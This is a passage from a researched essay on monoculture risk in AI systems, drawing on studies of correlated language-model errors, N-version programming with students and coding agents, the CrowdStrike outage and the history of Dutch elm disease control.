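In another version, each firm could hire only one person. Firms made worse hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. Only ranking applicants at random led to worse hires. Firms made their best hires with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike.

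The number of people rejected by every firm also depends on how selective the firms are, and a rule that rejects three quarters of applicants is harsh. Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that systematic exclusion was rare, although the models were clearly similar. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the researchers reworded the instructions.

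### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro already knew the outcomes and defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A 70% forecast for something that did not happen has an error of 0.7. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

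Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models had been extremely confident and right. Removing them changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. However, the filter cannot catch outcomes that only one or two of the models had seen.

A bigger difficulty is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast the chance of heads on a series of coin tosses, and each says 50%, give or take a random slip of about 10 percentage points. Both forecasts are far too low when the coin lands heads and far too high when it lands tails. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.96, even though their slips are independent.

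Unpredictable events must account for some of Spiro's correlation, but probably not all of it. The combined forecast of Metaculus's human users had about half the average squared error of the models' forecasts. If unpredictable events explain at most half of the models' error, they could produce a correlation of up to about 0.5, well below the observed 0.77. This limit is rough because the people could follow the news while a question was open. The three models also shared a clear bias, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

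Questions with fixed numerical answers avoid the problem of luck. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 small and medium-sized open models roughly estimate 529 quantities, ranging from extremely small to extremely large. Errors, measured in powers of ten, correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models.

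That comparison comes close to measuring what a company gains by using several models. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, while 30 answers with the correlation found between different models are equivalent to 1.65. Using several models therefore helps, but the gain is small compared with having 30 independent answers.

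The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same question. If a question were merely hard, independent guesses should fall on both sides of the right answer. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, though this pattern explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated each time it answered the same question. Mistakes in the answer key could also make the models appear to err together, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the results little.

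### Hard questions and tempting answers

A null model is the set of assumptions a researcher uses to work out how often independent models would agree. If those assumptions are poor, unrelated models can look connected.

Imagine an exam with 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Two unrelated models each get 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, so each has an overall error rate of 30%. A null model that uses only the overall rate predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions. In fact they will both be wrong on about 13 of the 100:

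- 50 easy questions × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5
- 50 hard questions × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5

Under the simpler null model, four of these shared failures look suspicious, even though the two AI models have only the exam in common. If both were wrong on 20 questions, difficulty would account for 13 of the shared failures, and the other seven would need another explanation.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. The 33% baseline for HELM assumes that a model answering incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Suppose instead that one option attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two 12.5% each. Two independent models that are both wrong will then choose the same option 59% of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found.

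In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg (also one of Kim's co-authors) and Raghavan reanalysed both leaderboards with a null model that allows for question difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to each answer option separately, so that it could also account for wrong options that many models choose. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the null model predicted.

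But estimating question difficulty from the models' own mistakes can hide a fault they share. If all five models in a study misread dates, they will all fail the questions about dates. The method then rates those questions as very hard and treats the shared errors as expected. The fault becomes visible only when the researchers add models that read dates correctly.

Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models' errors seemed unrelated, although the models probably had much in common. As the researchers added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. Similarly, 40 random forests, simple models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, looked independent until the researchers included other types of model.

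Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to justify what they let the null model explain, and can't just choose the null model that fits best. They recommend using a varied set of models, trying several defensible null models and investigating any disagreement between the results.

Jo and colleagues' results for HELM are ambiguous. The models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be too alike for the method to detect what they share. The Hugging Face results are clearer, because the models formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them and how. Differences in skill at particular subjects did not explain the groups, so Jo and colleagues concluded that those models do share some faults.

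Another way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli used questions about how one sentence relates to another, each answered by 100 people, and treated a question as hard if people disagreed a lot about it. On the main set of questions, the majority vote of nine models was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli graded the questions more finely. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, although the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

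Whether the null model matters depends on the decision. A bank that wants a backup model needs to know how often both models will fail together, whatever the cause. A question that both get wrong because it is hard does as much damage as one they get wrong because of a shared flaw, just as one fungus killed elms of several species. The null model matters when the bank considers replacing the backup. If the models fail together only because some questions are hard, another backup of the same accuracy will do no better, but if they share a flaw, a model without it could help.

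### Choosing models by their behaviour

Companies can choose models more easily by brand than by behaviour, since brands are public. Brand is a partial guide, because models from the same company agree on more of their wrong answers than models from different companies do. But Fortuna and Bertalanič did not detect greater similarity among models of the same family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. In tests of AI-written code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of models.

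In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict models' shared errors from their ordinary writing. They had 38 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then ran the answers through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their answers take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They repeated the calculation with the characters in random order to discount similarities that came only from using the same characters in similar proportions.

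They then gave the same 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the level expected by chance partly from how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. This accounts for wrong answers that many models tend to choose, but not fully for hard questions, because the calculation still uses each model's overall error rate. Uneven difficulty could inflate the scores, but it would not easily explain why some pairs shared fewer errors than others.

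Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank association was −0.216, on a scale where −1 would mean that the most different pairs always shared the fewest errors. The association was negative on all ten benchmarks, but strong enough to rule out zero on only four.

| How far apart the two models are | Shared errors, lowest band | Shared errors, highest band |
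|---|---|---|
| By patterns in their writing | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| By the meaning of their answers | 0.141 | 0.139 |

These scores are 0 when two models share no more errors than chance predicts. Pairs with the most different writing patterns scored 48% lower than pairs with the most similar patterns, but still shared more errors than chance predicts. Differences in meaning had almost no effect on the score, so two models can give answers that mean different things and still make the same mistakes elsewhere.

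An association of −0.216 is too weak to justify choosing a particular pair of models with confidence, because it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The method could still help a company draw up a shortlist, since it needs only samples of writing and no correct answers. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

A company with records of past cases can measure shared errors directly. Suppose its main model got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the company is considering two other models as a second check. Model A got 80 cases wrong, including 60 of the main model's errors. Model B got 100 wrong, including only 30 of the main model's errors. If a person reviews every case on which the two models disagree, at most 30 of the main model's errors go unnoticed with B, compared with up to 60 with A. B is the better check here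 even though it is less accurate, but the reviewer would have to settle at least 140 disagreements with B, compared with at least 60 with A.

Without a reviewer, the company needs another way to decide which model is right, and a majority vote often does this badly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how 15 models did on a legal exam. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could easily outvote the ones that were right. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with using each model in a team of its own copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

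### Exam answers and systems in use

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, which miss several kinds of failure. Each answer counts for one mark, so a harmless mistake scores the same as a dangerous one. Exams also usually miss rare faults. A fault that appears on one input in 100,000 has about a 13% chance of appearing at least once in HELM's 14,042 questions, but it would appear about ten times a day in a product that handles a million requests daily.

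The models in these tests also lacked the tools, documents and safeguards of a deployed system. Adding these could make the models' failures more or less independent. Tieman and Markou suggest applying their method to records of what agents do with their tools, but so far they have compared only the models' written answers.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to identify software packages relevant to cryptography, and calculated that the five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. It based this figure on how closely the models' outputs agreed. Five perfect models would always agree, and would count as only one evaluation, so we can't tell much from this figure about whether the models made the same mistakes.

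Bommasani and colleagues' records of job applications come from a system in use, but they show whom the models rejected, not whether those people would have done the job well. A person whom every model rejects may be a victim of a shared error or may be unsuited to all the jobs. The researchers also calculated that if everyone had applied for every position, each applicant would have received at least one recommendation, even though all the models came from the same supplier.

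## How software can be diversified and repaired, and hedges cannot

People can change software much faster than they can change a hedge. If a base model turns out to have a fault, a company can switch to another model the same day, and the developer may be able to correct the fault for every customer at once. Foresters could not correct the English elm's vulnerability to the disease, and a young tree takes decades to grow as tall as the one it replaces.

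The contrast between software and hedges is real but easy to overstate. Brighton and Edinburgh have kept thousands of elms alive, and some standard ways of protecting software do not protect a model's weights.

| Measure | Ordinary software | Model weights | Elms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run several versions side by side | Yes, if someone writes them | Yes, from the few models on offer | Mixed planting, which takes decades to mature |
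| Vary each copy automatically | Yes | Yes, but the copies keep the same mistakes | Not with a clone |
| Switch to an alternative | Minutes, if one is ready | Minutes, if the company has tested another model | Fell and replant |
| Restore from a saved copy | Yes | Yes, mistakes included | Suckers regrow, as susceptible as before |
| Correct every copy centrally | Yes | Only where products call the developer's servers | No |

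A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary software can usually trace it to particular lines and rewrite them. A model's behaviour comes from a vast number of weights acting together, so correcting a fault usually means training the model further and checking that nothing else got worse. Companies that downloaded the old weights, or fine-tuned a copy, keep the fault until they replace that copy themselves. They can often work around it sooner in the software around the model, for example with a rule that sends certain requests to a person.

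### Making every copy different

In 2004 Mark Stamp proposed in Communications of the ACM that software companies sell each customer a "metamorphic" copy, which does the same job as the others with substantially different code. All the copies might still contain the same flaw, such as a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold. But an attack on that flaw depends on details of the code, so an attacker would probably have to write a different attack for each version.

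Stamp acknowledged that diversifying software has limits. Computers need common rules to communicate, and an attack on those rules works against every copy. Varying the copies could also cause problems with development, performance and maintenance.

The method would not help with a model's mistakes. A developer can reorder a model's units, along with their connections, so that the file of weights looks quite different, but the model will still give the same answers, including the wrong ones. A malicious input that exploits the model's behaviour would also work on every copy. Changing the behaviour takes further training, and even that can leave many of a base model's biases in place, as the experiments on cognitive biases found. Stamp's proposal can still protect the ordinary programs around a model, such as its web server and tools.

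### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming goes further than Stamp's proposal. Several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 but found few uses outside safety-critical systems, because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

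Some of those systems used only two programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Swedish State Railways used a similar system around Gothenburg, which turned the signals red if the outputs differed. Two versions are enough when stopping is safe, because the system can stop without determining which program is right.

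All these designs assume that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson published the first experiment designed to test this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle), and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

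The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Each run produced 241 results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

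Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students' backgrounds did not obviously explain this. In the researchers' early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

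Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, and that a system might need more versions to compensate. They advised against relying on it where failure could kill people until there was more evidence.

### The same task for coding agents

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which use a language model to write and test programs. They tried 69 combinations of five agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-input trial.

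| Result on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' shared failures were 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. The agents' lower ratio may be misleading, because one very bad program can greatly raise the expected number. Without the agents' worst program, the expected number would be only about 30, and at least 419 shared failures would remain.

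Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 cross-agent pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. It also happened in many pairs written in different programming languages.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

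Those figures slightly overstate how well voting worked. One program caused more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173 each. Of the 11,844 trios that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that had never failed, so their majority was always correct. The 7,000 trios with at most one such program are a better test. About 22% of them never failed, because no two of their members went wrong on the same input.

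The trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419. Voting removed most of the scattered mistakes but had almost no effect on the main shared fault.

Voting is most useful to someone who cannot tell the good programs from the bad. Someone picking one of the 48 at random would have a 44% chance of getting a program that failed at least once in the trial, compared with 32% for a random trio that votes. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio would have failed 419 times.

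A broader test found a smaller benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested 12 models, most of them well behind today's best, on 224 programming contest problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were correct 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for a vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five. If the programs had failed independently, voting could have improved accuracy by more than twice as much.

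When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Yet these groups were correct slightly more often than the mixed ones, 92% of the time with three programs and 94% with five. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial screening, so more of the same-model groups came from them. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed.

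### Why separate authors make the same mistake

Most of the failing agent-written programs went wrong on the same geometry problem. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same for some triangles but not for long, flat ones.

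The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, a program with this fault uses the larger circle and wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

Careless slips tend to differ from one programmer to the next because there are many ways to mistype a line, but a hard problem with a plausible shortcut leads many people to the same wrong answer. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. About half of the 45 faults the researchers had found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove the individual slips but leave the shared misconceptions.

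Ambiguity can have the same effect. Ron and colleagues found that the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification also required programmers to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and under that rule their results can differ in borderline cases. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed.

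Knight and Leveson had denied that ambiguity caused any of the common faults in their experiment. Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which also fails in borderline cases because of the rule about nearly equal numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Whether to blame the person who wrote the specification or the student who read it is partly a matter of judgement, but it affects the remedy. Rewriting the specification would settle how to measure the angle, whereas catching the circle fault requires tests with long, flat triangles.

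A specification is therefore a shared component too. A company that gives three different models the same unclear instruction may get the same misreading from all of them.

### Protecting elms by felling them

Some repair is also possible for elms, though it is slow and never finished. The main method is sanitation felling, which means removing diseased trees before the beetles can breed in them.

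When Britain gave up its national felling campaign in 1972, a minister explained that the disease had taken a firm hold even where felling had been most vigorous (Hansard, 1972). According to Gibbs, the disease had "too many strings to its bow". It spread through joined roots, and it could also start from beetles breeding unnoticed in a branch blown off a healthy elm. By 1983 ministers could say only that felling and controls on moving elm wood had slowed the disease (Hansard, 1983).

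*Dutch elm disease revisited* (Harwood, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2011) reports that even intensive national control early in the epidemic would have made little long-term difference to the number of elms in Britain. The paper tested the common claim that the government did too little, too late, using a computer model that divided Britain into one-kilometre squares. Harwood and colleagues adjusted the model until it reproduced the historical epidemic, which implied that the second fungus had arrived in late 1962, and then reran it with different policies.

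That result comes from a model and covers the whole country over many years. Local control has done better. In 1976 *The beetle that is destroying Britain's landscape* contrasted two neighbouring counties. West Sussex had made little or no attempt at control, and more than 80,000 of its 91,000 elms were dead or dying. East Sussex had fought the disease from the first infected tree and was faring much better.

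Brighton, on the Sussex coast, still has around 17,000 elms. Knowable Magazine attributes their survival to unusual geography and a strict policy of felling and burning trees at the first sign of infection. The policy did not save one of the Preston Twins, a pair of elms planted in 1613 and thought to be the oldest and largest in the world, which the city felled in December 2019. Harwood and colleagues found that Brighton faces a new wave of disease every 15 to 20 years and that each wave requires much more intensive work.

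Edinburgh has felled diseased elms since 1976. The Arboricultural Association's *Dutch elm disease management in Edinburgh* describes how the work is organised. Surveyors spend 13 weeks each summer checking more than 1,000 sites. Where possible, tree crews deal with urgent cases within 48 hours by cutting out infected branches or by removing a ring of bark to keep the fungus from reaching other trees through the roots. They fell the remaining diseased trees by 31 March, before the beetles become active. Private owners have to pay to remove their own trees.

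Edinburgh recorded 1,384 diseased elms in 1986 and 264 in 2019. The decline was far from steady, with cases rising from 450 in 2006 to 1,230 in 2008. Felling explains only part of the decline, because there are also fewer elms left to infect, and the city has planted other species and a variety of elms in their place. The city recorded about 32,000 diseased elms between 1986 and 2020. Repair has kept its elms from vanishing, but it has meant felling a great many of them.

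Nobody could afford to give ordinary hedgerow elms such attention. The trimming that Forest Research recommends is cheaper, but it stops the trees from ever growing large.

### Breeding a better elm

Breeding resistant elms comes closest to correcting a fault at its source. Dutch researchers began in the 1930s and released their first resistant cultivar, 'Christine Buisman', in 1937. Martín and colleagues report that the cultivar, which came from Spain, coped badly with the Dutch climate and was highly susceptible to a different fungal disease.

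Breeders had selected the early cultivars for resistance to the first fungus, and the second badly damaged several of them. *Different Responses in Vascular Traits between Dutch Elm Hybrids* shows how much later hybrids can differ. Researchers infected ten-year-old trees of two cultivars with the current fungus. 'Groeneveld', which has only European ancestry, died within months. 'Dodoens', which has a Himalayan elm among its parents, responded by growing much narrower water vessels and was still growing vigorously several years later.

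Disease resistance alone also doesn't make a good tree. Edinburgh has planted resistant elms for more than a decade, and one American cultivar splits apart when it reaches about six metres. A cultivar that resists the fungus well in one place may do worse in another. In a Spanish trial, one elm performed better in Valencia than in Madrid, while three others performed better in Madrid.

The fungus is also still changing. Its two subspecies now interbreed in parts of Europe, which could produce forms that overcome today's resistant trees. Martín and colleagues therefore want resistance that depends on many genes, because a pathogen can more easily overcome resistance that depends on one. They also describe a less ambitious approach, already under way in Britain and France, which is to plant many different elms with partial resistance and accept that some will die.

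After about 90 years of breeding, few resistant elms are suitable for planting in the wild. Programmers can correct a fault in ordinary software within days, and a new version can reach every customer within minutes.

### Who can change a base model

The advantage is smaller for base models because few organisations can build one. Students in the 1986 experiment took about 48 hours on average to read the specification, design the program and test it. A company can ask coding agents for 48 versions of a program, but commissioning 48 base models would cost too much, so it has to choose from existing ones.

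Only someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it, which for the leading commercial models usually means the developer. Customers can change suppliers quickly if they have already tested an alternative. If they haven't, the switch may still take only minutes, but they may find that instructions that worked well on the old model work badly on the new one.

Attackers also adapt much faster than a fungus. The second fungus appeared decades after the first, when breeders had already been at work for several years. A person attacking an AI system can try a new prompt within seconds of the last one failing. Stamp pointed out that diseases reach their victims by chance, while attackers can choose the most widely used software because the results will be more spectacular. By 2004 virus writers were also using diversity themselves, disguising each new copy of a virus so that security programs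 would not recognise it.

### When the correction is the fault

A system that can send a correction to all machines can also send them a fault, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash can bring down the whole machine. The company sends out new versions of the program and, more often, small data files that describe suspicious behaviour. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* explains that new versions went to early adopters first and customers could choose which of their machines received them, but the data files had no such safeguards.

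CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a program version released in February. One type of data file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the twenty-first item, so the program never looked it up. The first four data files of this type, released in March and April, worked because they also accepted any value for that item.

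On 19 July a new file required a particular value in the twenty-first place. The program tried to read an item that did not exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic check should have blocked the file, but the check was also written as if there were 21 items. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, the company released the file partly because it trusted that check and earlier files had worked.

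CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. An organisation with a mix of operating systems therefore still had some working machines, while one whose main and backup servers all ran Windows and Falcon could have lost both.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not help many of the machines that had already crashed. A computer that crashes every time it starts may be unable to download a correction, so staff had to repair large numbers of them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again.

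### Releasing changes in stages

The main remedy is staged release, which CrowdStrike has since adopted for these files. Each new file goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, and CrowdStrike pauses after each step to check for crashes and false alarms. If something goes wrong, the company stops the release and withdraws the file. Customers can also choose when and where to install it. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

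Staged release creates a temporary mixture of old and new versions, so it provides some of the protection of diversity without anyone having to maintain two products permanently. However, the last group to receive a file waits longer for protection against a new attack.

It also depends on the fault appearing early. The July file caused crashes almost at once, so even a short pause would have been enough to catch the problem. But the mismatch that caused them had been in the program since February, and four successful releases had not revealed it.

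Faults in AI models are often harder to notice than a crash. Suppose a developer sends 1% of its million daily requests to a new version that fails on one input in 100,000. The fault has only about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day, and even then someone has to recognise that the answer is wrong. A bias in hiring recommendations might take months of records to detect. A developer that has kept the old weights can restore them within minutes of the discovery, but the applicants whom the new version wrongly rejected will already have lost those jobs.

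## When one base model is the better choice

The best base model on the market may fail less often than its rivals. A company that diversifies, as the comparison with elms suggests it should, may therefore have more failures, even if they are less likely to coincide.

### Ten systems and how their losses build up

Suppose a company runs ten AI systems. If all ten use one model, that model has a 1% chance each month of failing and taking every system down. If each system uses a different model, each model has a 2% chance of failing each month, independently of the others.

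Sometimes losses simply add up. If every failed system costs £10,000 in staff time, the average bill depends on the expected number of failures. For ten systems, that number is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 with the shared model and 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 with separate ones, so sharing halves the average bill.

Separate models are far safer if staff can cover for four failed systems but a fifth failure would stop the business. The shared model stops the business with probability 0.01. With separate models, at least five would have to fail in the same month. There are 252 ways to pick five systems out of ten, so the chance of exactly five failures is 252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵. Adding the much smaller chances of six or more gives about 0.0000007, or less than one in a million.

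For some companies, even one failure is a disaster. For example, all ten systems might have access to the same confidential records, so a leak from any system would expose them all. The chance that at least one of ten separate models fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the shared model, so sharing is better again.

With these numbers, separate models are more likely than the shared one to cause two or more failures (0.016 against 0.01), but much less likely to cause three or more (0.0009).

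### If the separate models are not independent

The figure of less than one in a million depends heavily on the models failing independently. If the failures of any two models have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of five or more failures rises to about 0.002. That holds whether the correlation comes from a shared shock or from varying conditions.

| | One shared model | Ten independent models | Ten models, correlation 0.1 |
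|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of five or more | 0.01 | 0.0000007 | 0.002 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.17 |

If five failures are a disaster, using different base models is still about five times safer than sharing one, down from 13,000 times. Diversity loses its advantage at a correlation of about 0.27 under varying conditions, and at about 0.5 with a shared shock, when half of each model's failures come from the shared cause.

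Real models may be that strongly correlated. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between their errors. Those errors were ordinary misjudgements, though, and rare breakdowns could be more or less correlated.

Few companies would want to maintain ten models, so the next table divides the ten systems as evenly as possible among fewer models, each with a 2% chance of failing. The last column adds a shock that hits all the models at once in 1 month out of 500, while keeping each model's overall failure rate at 2%.

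| Number of models | Chance of five or more failures, independent models | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.002 |

Two models are worse than the single, more reliable one, because each runs five systems and the failure of either is enough for a disaster. This result depends on how many system failures it takes to stop the business. If it took six, both models would have to fail, and the chance of that would be only 0.0004 if they failed independently. With either threshold, three models provide most of the protection. If a shared shock is possible, going from three models to ten barely helps.

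### Guarding one basket

In these examples the shared model is only twice as reliable as the others. The strongest argument for sharing is that concentrating money and expertise on one system could make it much more reliable than that.

Schneier conceded much of this case in the 2010 essay, half of an exchange with the security expert Marcus Ranum. Running two operating systems costs more and takes more expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that non-experts have set up. Schneier quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket "and then guard that basket", and also argued that two systems are little better than one and that a network with several kinds of machine is open to attacks on any of them. That last point matters most when a single break-in is a disaster.

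How well the shared model has to be guarded depends on whether losses simply add up. If they do, it only has to fail less often than the alternatives. If five failures would be a disaster and the alternatives' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the shared model has to fail less than 0.2% of the time, which is a tenth of each alternative's failure rate.

Ranum responded to the 2003 paper on Microsoft by arguing that Windows computers were set up too differently to be a monoculture. The security researcher Dan Geer, who co-wrote the paper, replied in a debate the following year, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004). He said that Ranum had confused monoculture with cloning, because machines need not be identical to fail together if enough of them share a weakness. He called the point at which enough of them do "a threshold you may recognize only after you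 have crossed it".

Both had a point, because some weaknesses are common to more machines than others. The same is true of AI systems that run on one base model.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued against Geer in the debate. He objected to "forced diversity" and wanted the market to decide which products succeeded. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reported his main example, the SQL Slammer worm, whose traffic measurably slowed the whole internet even though it infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on it. Charney concluded that diversity would require millions of operating systems rather than two.

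That conclusion is too strong. Slammer shows that diversity does not protect machines from harm that reaches them through a shared network. But when the harm depends on how many machines fail, having a few systems with sizeable market shares can reduce it a great deal, as Geer argued and the figures for three models show.

Geer agreed that diversity was expensive, but he countered the advice about guarding the basket with a good point, that people can repair only the flaws they know about. The Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was announced, and it started from more than 100 machines at once, so Geer inferred that somebody had known about the flaw beforehand. Careful guarding makes failure less likely, but a flaw that people miss can still affect every machine.

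A reader of Felten's essay for Princeton CITP used cryptography to argue for shared systems. Cryptographers prefer to design a very small number of security protocols, study them intensively and persuade everyone to use them. With many protocols, there would be too few experts to check them all, and holes would go unnoticed. Another reader replied that a protocol fits on a few pages while an operating system would fill a bookshelf, so nobody can check an operating system as thoroughly. A base model is even harder to check, because nobody can work out how it will behave by reading its weights.

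A shared system can also contain variety. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true quality the firms could only estimate. Firms that all used one estimate made worse hires than firms with independent estimates. Firms that all used the average of those estimates did best, because every decision drew on all the information.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building such a combined system may be impractical, since someone has to reproduce everybody's work. The combined system would also be a shared component, so an outage would affect every firm that used it. They give more weight to the objection that everyone may stop learning. If a shared ranking underrates an unfamiliar kind of candidate, nobody hires such people, so nobody gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

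### Why companies may share too much

A company choosing a model for itself usually ignores how its choice affects others. Popular products attract more attackers and let viruses spread faster, an extra risk Felten called the "monoculture penalty". People may accept it because a popular product works with what everyone else uses, and Felten allowed that a monoculture might be efficient for that reason.

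However, each new user raises the penalty for all the existing ones. Suppose every company using a popular model loses £100 a year for each other company that uses it. A company that joins 50 others expects to lose £5,000 a year. If the model is worth £6,000 a year more to it than the alternative, it gains £1,000 by joining. But the 50 others lose £100 each, so the 51 companies together are £4,000 worse off. Felten saw no practical way for the others to pay the newcomer to stay away.

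The example leaves out any benefit users bring one another, such as finding faults that the developer can fix. If that benefit were larger than £100, companies would share too little rather than too much.

Sharing can also do harm without attackers or breakdowns, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model showed. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire the highest-ranked remaining candidate on their list. Each firm can get its list from its own assessor or from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list, while the two assessors make independent mistakes.

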